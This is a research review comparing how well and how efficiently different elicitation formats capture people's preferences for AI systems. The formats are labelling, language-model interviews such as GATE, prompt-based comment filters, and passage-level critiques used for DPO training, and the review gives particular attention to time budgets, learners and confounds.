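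Better ways of learning from labels exist for this kind of task. Kim and colleagues inferred each Moral Machine visitor's priorities from eight choices, supplemented by what the group had in common. Their model gives every feature of an outcome a weight, adds up the weights for each option and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to compare the totals. Its predictions improved as they added more people, because each person's weights started from the group's average and moved away only as far as that person's choices required. In Study 2, eight labels took less than two minutes. The individual and pooled networks that Blair and colleagues trained did not combine individual and group information in this way.

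GPT-3.5, however, is weak by current standards, which probably held the dialogue back. A newer model might apply people's stated rules more reliably when given the same transcripts. Rerunning the test would take no more of the participants' time, and it would show whether the dialogue did worse in Study 2 because people had left out important information or because the learner failed to use it. Giving the same language model both transcripts and labels would also help separate the effect of the format from that of the learner. The experiment in the next section includes this control.

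### Labels that came after the conversation

Participants gave all 50 labels after the dialogue, including the 20 used as the test. By then they had watched several examples, put their criteria into words and considered alternatives, so they probably labelled faster and more consistently than newcomers would. The networks benefited from this preparation, but the time calculation above doesn't count it as part of their annotation time.

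If newcomers needed 25 seconds per label in Study 1, they could give only 38 labels in the time the dialogue takes, instead of 59, and labels would have a harder time catching up with the dialogue. The result of Study 2 is less sensitive to labelling speed. Its 30 labels would take as long as the dialogue only if each took 37 seconds, more than two and a half times the measured average. Slower labelling is therefore unlikely to reverse the per-minute result, although newcomers' labels might also be less consistent and so harder to learn from.

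The order also helps the dialogue. Several participants in Study 1 said the model's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant. Someone who has just agreed that picking up garbage is respectful will probably label the next sequences accordingly, and the transcript contains that criterion. So some of the dialogue's accuracy may come from influencing the judgments it was supposed to predict.

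This also puts the non-reflective version at a disadvantage. If it had only the explanations from before reflection, it was predicting people's new views from their old ones. If participants had never seen the model's suggestions, their first explanations might have matched their labels better. Changes of mind seem to matter less in Study 2, where only one of nine participants went back to explain the first examples again, compared with seven of 21 in Study 1. The reflective version's advantage was no smaller in Study 2, which suggests that reflection also helps people communicate views they already hold, though nine participants are too few to be confident about this.

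Blair and colleagues would reply that people often form their preferences by thinking about them, so a considered view is a better target than a first reaction. That is reasonable if the considered view lasts. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found that people who made kidney-allocation choices in ten separate sessions did not always answer consistently, which gives some reason to doubt that it does. Having participants label again a week later would show whether the dialogue had captured a lasting view. A second group that only gave labels would show how quickly and consistently people label without a dialogue first.

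## Five minutes each: questions from a language model compared with labelling

Blair and colleagues used a different learner for each format. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, used GPT-4 as the learner for every format and limited each participant to five minutes. Their approach, generative active task elicitation (GATE), has a language model question a user and then predict the user's judgments from the transcript. Answers to open questions were significantly better than labels at predicting which articles people wanted to read. Extra time can't explain that result, though the labels were judgments of single articles rather than choices between two.

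### Three kinds of question

GPT-4 writes each question after reading the conversation so far, with instructions to ask whatever would reveal the most about the user's preferences. Li and colleagues tested three kinds of question on separate groups. The first asks the user to judge an example the model has invented, such as an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine". The second is a yes-or-no question about a general preference, such as whether the user enjoys articles about health and wellness. The third is an open question, such as what hobbies the user has and why they find them captivating.

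Judging an invented example is much like labelling a single item, except that users may answer in as much detail as they like. One participant was asked whether it is ethical to steal bread from a large corporation to feed one's family. They gave a judgment, a reason and an exception: they probably wouldn't mind in that case, but would if the motive was to get back at the corporation.

Li and colleagues describe the aim of elicitation as a trade-off between cost and accuracy. Let C(s) be the cost of producing a set of answers s, and A(f, f̂(s)) the distance between the person's own judgments f and the model's predictions f̂(s). A good method minimises the expected value of

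α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

where α and β set how much each term matters. The paper also states the aim informally as something to maximise, α times alignment minus β times cost. The two weights swap roles, but both versions penalise high cost and poor alignment. In the first version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had put a plus sign between cost and alignment in the informal statement. Taken literally, that would reward either high cost or poor alignment, so it looks like a slip.

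None of the methods optimises this formula directly. The experiment gives each method five minutes of the user's time and compares the resulting alignment. This equalises effort only if effort is measured in minutes. The paper also suggests measuring it by the number of words a user types, and five minutes of open answers probably takes more typing than five minutes of labelling.

### Six methods and one learner

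The study had 388 participants, most of them from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Some said which articles they would like to read, others said when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and others said which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Each person used only one method.

| Method | Articles | Stealing bread | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on randomly chosen articles | 30 people | – | – |
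| Labels on articles chosen for variety (active learning) | 31 | – | – |
| Written description of one's preferences | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Invented examples | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| Open questions | 31 | 31 | 19 |

Both labelling groups judged real news articles. For the active-learning group, the software sorted the articles into 15 clusters and took one from each in turn. Li and colleagues ran these groups only for articles because they had no ready pool of examples for the other two topics. If each label took 10 to 16 seconds, as in the caption and farm studies, a participant could label about 20 to 30 articles in five minutes.

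Afterwards, all participants judged a fixed set of test cases (16 articles, 28 bread scenarios or 54 email addresses). GPT-4 read each person's labels, answers or written description and estimated how likely that person was to say yes to each case.

Because GPT-4 was the learner for every format, a difference in prior knowledge can't favour the interview. But a shared learner can still suit one format better than another. GPT-4 may have learned less from the article labels than a specialised recommender would have, just as language models learned less than a small network from the kidney-allocation choices. The study therefore compares the formats as GPT-4 uses them. A second test, using the best available learner for each format, would show how much the choice of learner affects the comparison.

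### Scoring how quickly a method learns

The study's main metric is based on p(correct), the probability that the model gives to the answer the person chose. If GPT-4 puts the chance of a yes at 0.8, p(correct) is 0.8 when the person says yes and 0.2 when they say no. Li and colleagues averaged p(correct) over the test cases after each minute of interaction, using the transcript up to that point, and subtracted the average from before any interaction. The metric is the area under the resulting curve.

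Here is a hypothetical example with two methods.

| Minutes of interaction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in p(correct), questions | 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Change in p(correct), labels | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

With straight lines between the points, the first minute of questions adds (0 + 0.06)/2 = 0.03 to the area, the second adds 0.07 and the other three add 0.08 each, for a total of 0.34. The questions have a larger area than the labels, even though the labels end up higher.

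Dividing the gap in area by five gives the format effect averaged over every budget from zero to five minutes, (0.34 − 0.25)/5 = 0.018, measured in p(correct) instead of accuracy. At five minutes, the format effect is −0.02. The area is a sensible metric for a product whose users may leave at any moment, but the final score is a better one for a research team that pays everyone for the full five minutes.

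GPT-4 also takes time to write its questions. Li and colleagues subtracted this delay from each participant's time and carried the last score forward to the five-minute mark. If someone spent one minute waiting, their curve would be flat from minute 4 onwards. This is reasonable if the metric is meant to capture the work of answering. But a developer who pays for the whole session also pays for the waiting, and GATE's gains would arrive later if the waiting were counted. The labelling groups didn't have to wait for GPT-4, so the subtraction probably raises GATE's area under the curve relative to theirs. It doesn't raise the final score, and GATE participants had, if anything, less time to answer by that point.

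### Open questions against labels

For articles, open questions had a significantly larger area than random labelling or active learning. When Li and colleagues later gave the same transcripts to a newer model, GPT-4o, open questions still significantly outperformed all the alternatives on this topic. Li and colleagues show the size of the lead only in a chart. VentureBeat's *How can AI better understand humans?* puts GATE's improvement at about 0.05, but doesn't say which method or topic this refers to.

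The likely reason is that one open answer can cover many articles. Someone who writes that they like science and avoid finance gives the model information about every article on either subject, while a label concerns a single article. With only 20 or 30 labels, some topics may never come up.

Part of GATE's lead seems to come from improving faster. GATE methods generally stayed ahead on the final score, but the gaps were less often significant. In an appendix, Li and colleagues conclude that GATE improves quickly and then stagnates, and that continuing after that may not be worthwhile. If the results from labelling were still improving at five minutes, a longer session would favour labelling, so the ranking could change under the 15-minute budget used by the study in the next section.

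GATE also improved on a second metric, which ignores the exact probabilities and measures whether the model ranks the cases a person accepts above the ones they reject. These improvements were smaller than those in the area, especially for open questions, and the results varied more from person to person. Some of GATE's advantage on p(correct) may therefore come from more confident or better calibrated probabilities, which matter less if a system only needs to put articles in the right order.

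### Questions against written descriptions

The evidence that GATE beats written descriptions is weaker. The 2023 version of the paper reports that GATE did better in 6 of 10 settings on the final score and 7 of 10 on area. Three kinds of question and three topics make nine settings, so the tenth is unclear. The counts also include differences that could easily be due to chance. A fair coin flipped 10 times would land heads at least 7 times about 17% of the time. Yes-or-no questions were more consistent, beating written descriptions on all three topics.

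GATE's significant advantage on email addresses comes partly from the weakness of the written descriptions, which made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Only the invented examples did significantly better than no interaction, which suggests that people find it easier to recognise a valid address than to state the rules. Something close to a label may therefore be the better format for this kind of task.

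Replacing GPT-4 with the newer GPT-4o as the learner did not help. Open questions fell behind on email addresses because GPT-4o took people's answers too literally. For example, one participant answered no when asked whether an address should contain a full stop after the @ sign, but later accepted user@domain.edu. GPT-4 predicted this correctly, while GPT-4o predicted that the participant would reject the address.

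On stealing bread, all three kinds of question did better than no interaction, but none differed significantly from written descriptions. With about 30 people per group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations, which is large. The study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either format. It was too small to show that GATE and existing methods perform equally well on moral reasoning, despite the word "matching" in the abstract. No one labelled scenarios from an existing pool, so we can't tell from this experiment whether questions beat ordinary labels on moral values.

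### Equal minutes and equal effort

The labelling and question groups were matched on time. Both used the same chat window, which showed no new questions after five minutes but let participants finish their last answer. The people who wrote a description could submit before their five minutes were up, so they may have spent less time. Effort therefore remains a confound in the comparison with written descriptions, and it favours GATE. A minimum writing time would have reduced this confound, although people who have run out of things to write may not use the extra minutes well.

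Tasks that take the same time can also differ in effort. On a 1-to-7 scale of mental demand, participants generally rated GATE no more demanding than writing a description, and often less. According to the abstract, GATE also takes less effort than labelling examples, but the results section compares GATE only with writing, and lists labelling and yes-or-no questions as the least demanding tasks. Open questions, which gave the best article predictions, may well have taken more effort per minute than labelling. The study held time constant but not effort, so it can't rule out that part of the gain comes from people thinking harder.

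The survey also gives a reason not to judge a method by how complete people think their answers are. Before and after seeing the test cases, participants rated how well they had covered their preferences. The average rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for stealing bread. The trial of Moral Graph Elicitation asked people whether they felt represented without first showing them such cases, so its high scores may have the same weakness.

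Questions can also change the preferences they are meant to measure, as may have happened in the dialogue studies. To check this, Li and colleagues compared the share of people who said yes to each test case after GATE with the share after writing a description, and found no sign of a shift. This suggests that group averages held steady, but individual changes in opposite directions would cancel out. Participants could also look back at their conversation while judging the test cases. The researchers told them to follow their intuition if it conflicted with an earlier answer, but could not check whether they did.

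### What pairwise labels might change

Li and colleagues had no group that chose between two articles. People could make fewer of these choices than single-article labels in five minutes, but each choice may reveal more. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, pairwise choices beat single-item labels at equal time, at least in longer sessions, so the advantage of open questions over single-article labels may not extend to preference labels.

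Developers can also combine the two formats, as Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026) do in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*. A language model interviews someone looking for a flat, and pairwise choices then refine the result. When the language model turned the interview directly into numerical weights for features such as rent and floor area, the starting point was worse than a fixed one that ignored the interview. When it only ranked the features and a statistical procedure set the weights, pairwise accuracy was 25% better. The benefit of an interview therefore depends heavily on how the learner uses it. However, the researchers simulated the users and limited the number of queries, so their results don't show how a person should divide five minutes between talking and choosing.

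### Newer question-askers, mostly tested on simulated people

Several newer methods are designed to ask better questions than GATE. Dou and Liu (2026), in *TO-GATE*, train a model to avoid unhelpful questions and report a 9.32% improvement on standard benchmarks. *BED-LLM* (2025) chooses questions by how much information the answers are expected to provide, and led to better film recommendations for 200 invented user profiles. Tiwari, Jabarian and Gray (2026), in *GUIDE*, report better investment recommendations after only a few questions. All three papers tested their methods with simulated users.

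Experiments with simulated users can't measure a person's time, so researchers usually count turns instead. Li and colleagues did this in a side experiment with five turns per method. But the time per turn can vary widely. *ProCompNav* (2026) timed 20 people as they helped a system work out which object they wanted it to find. The median answer took 9.25 seconds for an open question and 2.69 seconds for a yes-or-no question. At those speeds, five open questions take about 46 seconds and five yes-or-no questions take about 13, so the open format takes more than three times as long for the same number of turns.

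The simulated users in that study also wrote long replies to open questions, while most real users wrote three words or fewer. Simulations can therefore exaggerate how much open questions reveal and hide the effort of answering them. *Beyond Labels* (2026) offers a better approach by estimating how long people take to answer each type of question and picking the question with the most expected information per unit of time.

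Simulating users is especially risky in research on values. Li and colleagues found that results with simulated users predicted which methods would work best with real people for recommending articles and validating email addresses, but not for judging when it is acceptable to steal bread.

### An hour of questions about values

Longer interviews with real people don't necessarily help. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten broad questions about the person, then three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants also answered 25 questions about dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices.

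GPT-5 scored 40.0% with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants scored 40.7%. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about three points. For 26 of the participants, Su and colleagues also replaced the tailored follow-ups with four fixed ones. Accuracy was 39.4% with the fixed questions and 40.2% with the tailored ones, a difference easily explained by chance. The fixed questions and answers were somewhat shorter, which if anything favoured the tailored ones.

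The interviews seem to have missed the information needed to predict people's choices. Another language model checked the transcripts and found that in 85% of GPT-5's errors on the multiple-choice dilemmas, nothing in the interview distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. People had talked about their fears, values and ways of coping, which rarely settle a specific dilemma. GATE's questions were about the same topic as its test cases, stealing bread, which probably explains why five minutes of them improved predictions when an hour on someone's character did not help with the dilemmas.

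Fatigue may also limit what a long interview can add. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people who typed their answers wrote less and less after about the tenth turn, while the decline was much smaller among those who spoke. Labelling can become tiring too, so a fair comparison over a longer session would have to measure fatigue in both tasks.

Su and colleagues had no labelling group, but in an hour each person could have judged 120 dilemmas at 30 seconds each, about twice the time participants needed for the self-driving car dilemmas. Those labels might predict judgements of further dilemmas of the same kind quite well. But Su and colleagues' 25 questions covered many kinds, from trolley problems to dividing money, so the labels would have to span a similar range to be useful.

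## Fifteen minutes each: labels, rules and written instructions

Five minutes may be too short to test labels fairly. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) presents a tool that helps people build their own filters for social media comments. The tool followed an experiment that the three ran with colleagues and presented earlier that year at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The experiment gave people 15 minutes with each of three methods and saved their filters every 30 seconds, so we can follow the methods' ranking over the full 15 minutes.

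### Three ways to build a comment filter

Thirty-seven people who were not programmers each built a filter for comments they personally wanted to remove. They did this three times, with a different system each time:

- In the label system, participants marked individual comments as ones to remove or keep. A supervised classifier learned from these single-item labels, and the system then looked for the comments it was least certain about and showed those next.
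- In the rule system, participants listed words and phrases to catch, with the option of asking for synonyms. They could also require a comment to match two lists at once.
- In the prompt system, participants described in ordinary language what they wanted to remove, and a generative language model applied the description.

Rules and prompts are both forms of structured value elicitation.

Time spent waiting for the software did not count towards the 15 minutes. After using each system, participants spent three minutes looking at how their filter had handled the test comments, which could have helped them with the next system. The order of the systems varied between participants, and the researchers found no significant effect of order.

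Each participant labelled 100 randomly chosen comments as a personal test set. Tastes differed a lot. On half of the comments, at most 75% of participants held the majority view.

### Equal accuracy, unequal F1

The researchers measured accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of removed comments that the person did want to remove. Recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter catches. F1 combines the two:

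F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On average, participants wanted to remove 35 of their 100 test comments. The table shows how four hypothetical filters would perform on such a set.

| Filter | Unwanted comments removed (of 35) | Acceptable comments removed (of 65) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 12 | 63% | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
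| Broad | 17 | 19 | 63% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Removes nothing | 0 | 0 | 65% | – | 0 | 0 |
| Removes everything | 35 | 65 | 35% | 0.35 | 1 | 0.52 |

The broad filter catches seven more unwanted comments than the cautious one but also removes seven more acceptable ones, so accuracy stays the same. F1 rises by 0.13 because it doesn't count acceptable comments that are correctly left alone. The researchers preferred F1 to accuracy because most comments were acceptable, so a filter that removed nothing would have been 65% accurate. But F1 can favor filters that remove too much, and removing everything gives the best F1 in the table.

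The real results look much like the step from the cautious filter to the broad one. After 15 minutes, prompts beat labels by 0.205 in recall and 0.141 in F1, with no significant difference in accuracy. With 35 unwanted comments per person, the recall gap means prompts caught about seven more of them. Since accuracy was about the same, they must also have removed roughly seven more acceptable comments. Someone being harassed may gladly accept that trade, but a video creator who worries about deleting legitimate comments might not.

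### The ranking at 5, 10 and 15 minutes

The table gives the differences between systems at three points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Comparison | Measure | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus labels | F1 | 0.159* | 0.159* | 0.141* |
| | Recall | 0.190* | 0.227* | 0.205* |
| | Precision | 0.131* | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| | Accuracy | 0.017 | 0.006 | −0.003 |
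| Rules minus labels | F1 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.036 |
| | Recall | −0.087 | −0.043 | −0.027 |
| | Precision | 0.100 | 0.099* | 0.097* |
| | Accuracy | −0.004 | −0.006 | −0.004 |
| Prompts minus rules | F1 | 0.155* | 0.133* | 0.105* |

Prompts had the highest F1 throughout. Based on the published standard error, their final lead over labels was about 0.07 to 0.22. Rules had higher precision than labels but never significantly higher F1.

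On average, participants' prompts reached 95% of their peak F1 within five minutes. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the next ten minutes can have added at most about 0.05. Prompts finished 0.141 ahead of labels, so after five minutes they were already about 0.09 ahead of the 15-minute labels. This is approximate, because some people took longer than average to reach 95%. Still, it suggests that five minutes of prompt writing beats 15 minutes of labelling, at least with this classifier.

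### What a longer session might change

The label and rule systems were still improving at 15 minutes, while prompts had levelled off. Participants made fewer and fewer changes to their prompts but kept labelling and adding keywords. Between 5 and 15 minutes, prompts' lead over rules shrank by 0.050 and their lead over labels by 0.018. If those rates continued, rules would catch up after another 21 minutes and labels after another 78.

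I would not put much weight on either estimate. Curves like these usually flatten, so catching up could take much longer or never happen. The drop of 0.018 is also less than half the standard error of the lead at either time, so it could easily be noise. The experiment shows that prompts were better than rules for sessions of up to 15 minutes and that their lead was shrinking, but it can't show which would be better after an hour.

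The choice of time limit affects the conclusions, even within the 15 minutes. At five minutes, prompts were significantly more precise than labels. By ten minutes the difference was no longer significant, because the label system had started with very low precision and improved quickly.

Machine learning researchers know this problem well from comparing algorithms. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, warns that a single performance figure hides how strongly a ranking can depend on the amount of data, and describes a comparison in which the learning curves crossed in 15 of 36 cases. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), one image-recognition network was significantly better than another with 24 training examples and significantly worse with 240. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) tested a procedure that drops the weakest algorithms after a little training and gives the rest more data. The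 procedure found the best algorithm less often when the curves tended to cross. These comparisons are all between learners given the same kind of data, but the curves for two data formats could cross in the same way.

The tool may also partly explain why prompts plateaued. Participants often saw what was wrong with a prompt but didn't know how to fix it, and adding a new category of unwanted comments was easier than making an existing description more specific. In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues had 16 social media users label 20 comments, including at least 10 for which the language model's predictions were uncertain. The tool rewrote each person's instructions to fit the labels. Participants then refined their filters three times, for instance by explaining a mistake or choosing between suggested edits, and F1 improved significantly.

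However, an automatic procedure that started from the same filter and used only the original labels did about as well. The participants' extra work therefore brought no measurable gain, although a study of 16 people could miss a small one. All 16 still preferred refining the filter themselves, and they rated it as more effective. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effort people had put in may have biased these ratings, a concern that also arose with the moral graph trial.

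### Labelling was less demanding

The 15-minute experiment gave each method equal time, but participants rated both rules and prompts as significantly more demanding and frustrating than labels. One participant explained that writing a prompt meant thinking it through, applying it, noticing some small thing to fix and then applying it again. If reported demand measures effort, prompts took more effort than labels, and some of their lead could come from people thinking harder.

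Ratings on a five-point scale can't be converted into minutes, so there is no way to calculate a result at equal demand. But if five minutes of prompting beat 15 minutes of labelling, as the earlier rough estimate suggests, prompting would have to be more than three times as demanding per minute to explain the whole lead. That seems unlikely, though the ratings can't rule it out.

The easiest method depended on how clearly people knew what they wanted. Labelling suited participants with only an intuitive sense of what bothered them. They could react to one comment at a time, and some trusted the algorithm to find the pattern more than they trusted themselves to describe it. Prompts were easiest for people who already had a general preference, such as removing violent content or hate speech. One of them said that a rule might need a thousand words to cover what a language model could infer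 from ten. Rules worked best for specific topics and events. One participant said they would use them to avoid all mention of a distressing event such as a bombing, where a short list of words would be enough.

Participants found labelling frustrating when they could already say what they wanted. One objected to making dozens of small decisions to convey a preference they could have stated directly. Another wanted to remove calls for violence but couldn't find any to label. In a new community with few comments, labelling could be almost useless for rare kinds of abuse, however long someone spends on it.

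These differences affect how well the average result generalizes. Although prompts had a higher F1, participants did not find them significantly easier to use or significantly better at meeting their moderation needs. A person with vague preferences who gives up on a prompt after two minutes might get a better filter by labelling for ten minutes.

### How much of the gap comes from the learner

The three systems also used different learners, whereas Li and colleagues gave every format to GPT-4. A language model has already learned a great deal about harassment and hate speech, so a short description is enough for it to recognise comments the person never mentioned. The supervised classifier learned its user's preferences only from a limited number of labels. The rule system hardly learned at all, since it looked for the words people had listed.

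The results for rules suggest that the language model was responsible for much of the gap. Rules and prompts both ask people to state what they want removed, yet prompts finished 0.105 ahead on F1, while rules were only 0.036 ahead of labels. Stating a preference in words therefore helped little until a language model interpreted them. Some of the difference between rules and prompts still comes from their format, because keywords can't express everything a sentence can. One participant made a list of words for personal attacks and another for organisations, but found that requiring both did not capture attacks against an organisation.

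Comparisons that use the same model for both formats tend to show smaller gaps. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had models moderate posts from the social network Bluesky, using either its written policy or examples of its past decisions. On 1,000 random posts, the best model reached an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples. Only about 27 of those posts were harmful, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. Some other models, including Qwen models, did worse with examples, so the format still matters for weaker models. Majumdar and colleagues also didn't match the time people spent producing the policy and the examples. The policy is about 3,000 words long, far more than anyone would write in 15 minutes.

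Labels can also add information that written rules leave out. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, gave two models a set of moderation rules, then added past decisions on similar posts. These decisions generally helped Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed list of answers, but helped the other model less consistently. Some participants in the 15-minute experiment similarly pasted misclassified comments into their prompts as examples, so the prompt system's results already reflect a few labels.

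With enough labels and a capable learner, labelling can do better than written instructions. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, replaced the trained models in 24 language-processing papers with Jev. A written question alone matched the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had learned from the paper's own labels. The most common reason it fell short was that annotators had followed a convention that couldn't be inferred from the label's name. Personal filters probably have the same problem, since people may apply distinctions they have never put into words.

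Šuppa and Kopčan then trained other models on 500 labels for each of 13 tasks and measured how much of the gap between the written question and the published method they closed. Small language models closed a median of 59%, and a much larger one closed 97%, so a stronger classifier might have narrowed the 0.141 gap in the filter experiment too. But choosing between versions of each model required extra labels, bringing the total to between 876 and 1,500 per task. At 10 seconds per label, that is roughly two and a half to four hours of work, while 15 minutes would yield only 90 labels.

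## Marking passages compared with choosing the better response

The comment filters only had to sort what other people had written. CH-Wang and colleagues used human feedback to train a language model that writes its own responses, which people then judged. Their annotators marked passages they liked or disliked in a response and said why. Such explained critiques are a form of structured value elicitation. The trained model did better than one trained on plain choices between responses, and marking took only 9% longer than choosing, so annotator time explains very little of the gain. But a language model also rewrote the disliked passages, and some of the gain may come from those rewrites.

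### From a marked passage to a training pair

The annotators read long answers to demanding questions about a document, such as a news article or a research paper. One question asked for a staff training programme for fast-food restaurants, inspired by a customer review. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, wrote two answers to each question.

In a pilot, three annotators explained their marks in their own words, and the researchers sorted the explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. Four new annotators then marked passages in both answers, ticked the reasons that applied and finally chose the better answer. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer.

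The same Llama model then revised each answer. It received the document, the question and all of the annotator's marks, and corrected the disliked passages one at a time, from beginning to end. An answer with three disliked passages therefore has four versions, the original and three revisions. Each version is paired with the next for training, and the later one is treated as the better response.

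Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on such pairs without a separate reward model. For a prompt x with winner w and loser l, it minimises

−log σ( β log[π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, π₀ is that probability before training, β is a scaling constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a response's reward defined by how much more likely training has made it. CH-Wang and colleagues tried DPO and three variants on every kind of pair and kept whichever did best on validation data.

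### Thirty-six extra seconds

The full protocol took 455 seconds per pair of answers, and just choosing the better one took 419. If annotators had spent the extra 36 seconds per pair on more choices, they would have labeled about 301 training pairs instead of 277. Based on the learning curve from Anthropic's helpfulness data, 9% more labels would raise a reward model's accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point.

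The extra 36 seconds seem surprisingly short. Annotators marked about ten passages per pair of answers and ticked nearly four reasons for each passage, which leaves 3.5 seconds per passage. Highlighting text and ticking four boxes surely takes longer, so they must have saved time elsewhere, perhaps because the marks made the final choice easier. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that people who compare two long answers already think about what is good and bad in each, so recording it adds little time.

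They cite an older experiment in support, but it found a much larger overhead. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, timed four people who classified film reviews as positive or negative. Highlighting the passages that supported the verdict took three of them roughly twice as long as the verdict alone, and the fourth four and a half times as long. The published rates imply about 5 to 11 extra seconds per highlighted passage. At that rate, ten passages would add 50 to 110 seconds to a 419-second choice, or 12% to 26%. Even at 26%, the extra time would be enough for only about 70 more preference labels.

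### From Elo ratings to win rates

Four people made 263 comparisons between the models' answers to 40 new prompts. CH-Wang and colleagues summarised the results as Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

The last column of the table applies this formula to each model's rating and that of the model trained on plain choices.

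| Training data | Pairs | Elo | 95% interval for the difference from the top model | Win rate against plain choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama model) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 38% |
| Full rewrites, imitation only | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 38% |
| Plain choices | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | – |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 59% |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 70% |
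| Stepwise edits, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 71% |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 73% |

The top model leads plain choices by 169 points, which means it should win 73% of direct comparisons. The interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or from 51% to 81%. The human judgments only just rule out a tie, which is unsurprising with about 12 comparisons for each pair of models. They don't show a clear difference between any two ways of using the edits.

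An automated judge based on GPT-4 made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts, which gave a lead of 253 points, or an 81% win rate (77% to 84%). This estimate is more precise, but it reflects which answers GPT-4 prefers. Both sets of intervals account for the choice of prompts, but not for differences that might arise from retraining the same models.

### What differed besides the feedback

Stepwise editing produced almost five times as many training pairs as plain choices, but the number of pairs hardly matters here. Cutting the edits to 277 pairs lowered the Elo score by only 14 points, which corresponds to a 52% win rate for the larger set. CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their protocol is more than nine times faster per pair, but they rightly caution against relying on pair counts alone. They also attribute the rise from 1612 to 1634 to the 9% of extra time. But both of those models needed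 marked passages, so the gain should be measured from the score of 1465 for plain choices.

The annotator time that went into each model is harder to work out. The edits come from 277 marked answers. Annotators marked two answers at a time, so that is about 139 sessions, or 17.5 hours at 455 seconds each. Collecting 277 separate plain choices would take 32 hours. If the model trained on choices used 277 separate ones, it took almost twice as much annotator time and still performed worse. However, the paper doesn't explain how the number of choices relates to the number of marked answers, so this is uncertain.

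The models also had different starting points. The plain-choice model started from the original Llama, while every model trained on edits started from a version already trained to imitate the full rewrites. That version was no better than the original (1377 against 1383), but the extra training may still have prepared it for the next stage. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier experiments in which DPO benefited from such a first step. Training the plain-choice model to imitate the chosen answers first would have given it a similar preparation.

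The shared starting point also weakens the evidence for marking only one passage per answer. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest this might work well because the reduced sample of edits did almost as well as the full set, but the model trained on that sample had already learned to imitate rewrites based on all the marks. A fair test would collect one mark per answer from the beginning, and would also show how much time this saves.

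### How much the rewriting model may have contributed

In the plain-choice data, the winner is an answer that Llama wrote in one attempt, whereas in the edited data, the model has revised the winner at least once, using the document and a list of faults. The model was also instructed to fix formatting errors at every step, whether or not the annotator had marked them. These revisions could improve the training data even if the marks contained little useful information.

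Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They found that DPO's performance depends largely on the quality of the winners and much less on that of the losers. In the simple case where β is 1 and the losers are ordinary answers from the original model, the ideal result of training is a model that writes answers just like the winners. Anything that produces better winners should therefore help, including revision without human guidance.

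Better winning responses can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained only to imitate the full rewrites did no better than the original. The contrast between versions also seems to matter, at least with so few examples.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested revision without human feedback. GPT-4-turbo made small improvements to answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and each original and its revision became a training pair. For comparison, GPT-4-turbo chose the better of two Llama answers. Both datasets used the same 32,000 prompts. The best model trained on revisions gained 7.65 percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a test with known answers, compared with 4.65 for the best model trained on choices. On a later set of questions, the gains were 5.95 and 5.35. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, training on choices produced the larger gain, 7.63 compared with 5.08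 for revisions.

Revision can therefore beat selection on some tests without any annotation. This result may not fully carry over to CH-Wang and colleagues' text-span study, because GPT-4-turbo was much stronger than the model it helped train. In the text-span study, Llama revised its own answers, so its revisions provided less to learn from, and it might have missed many of the faults that people marked.

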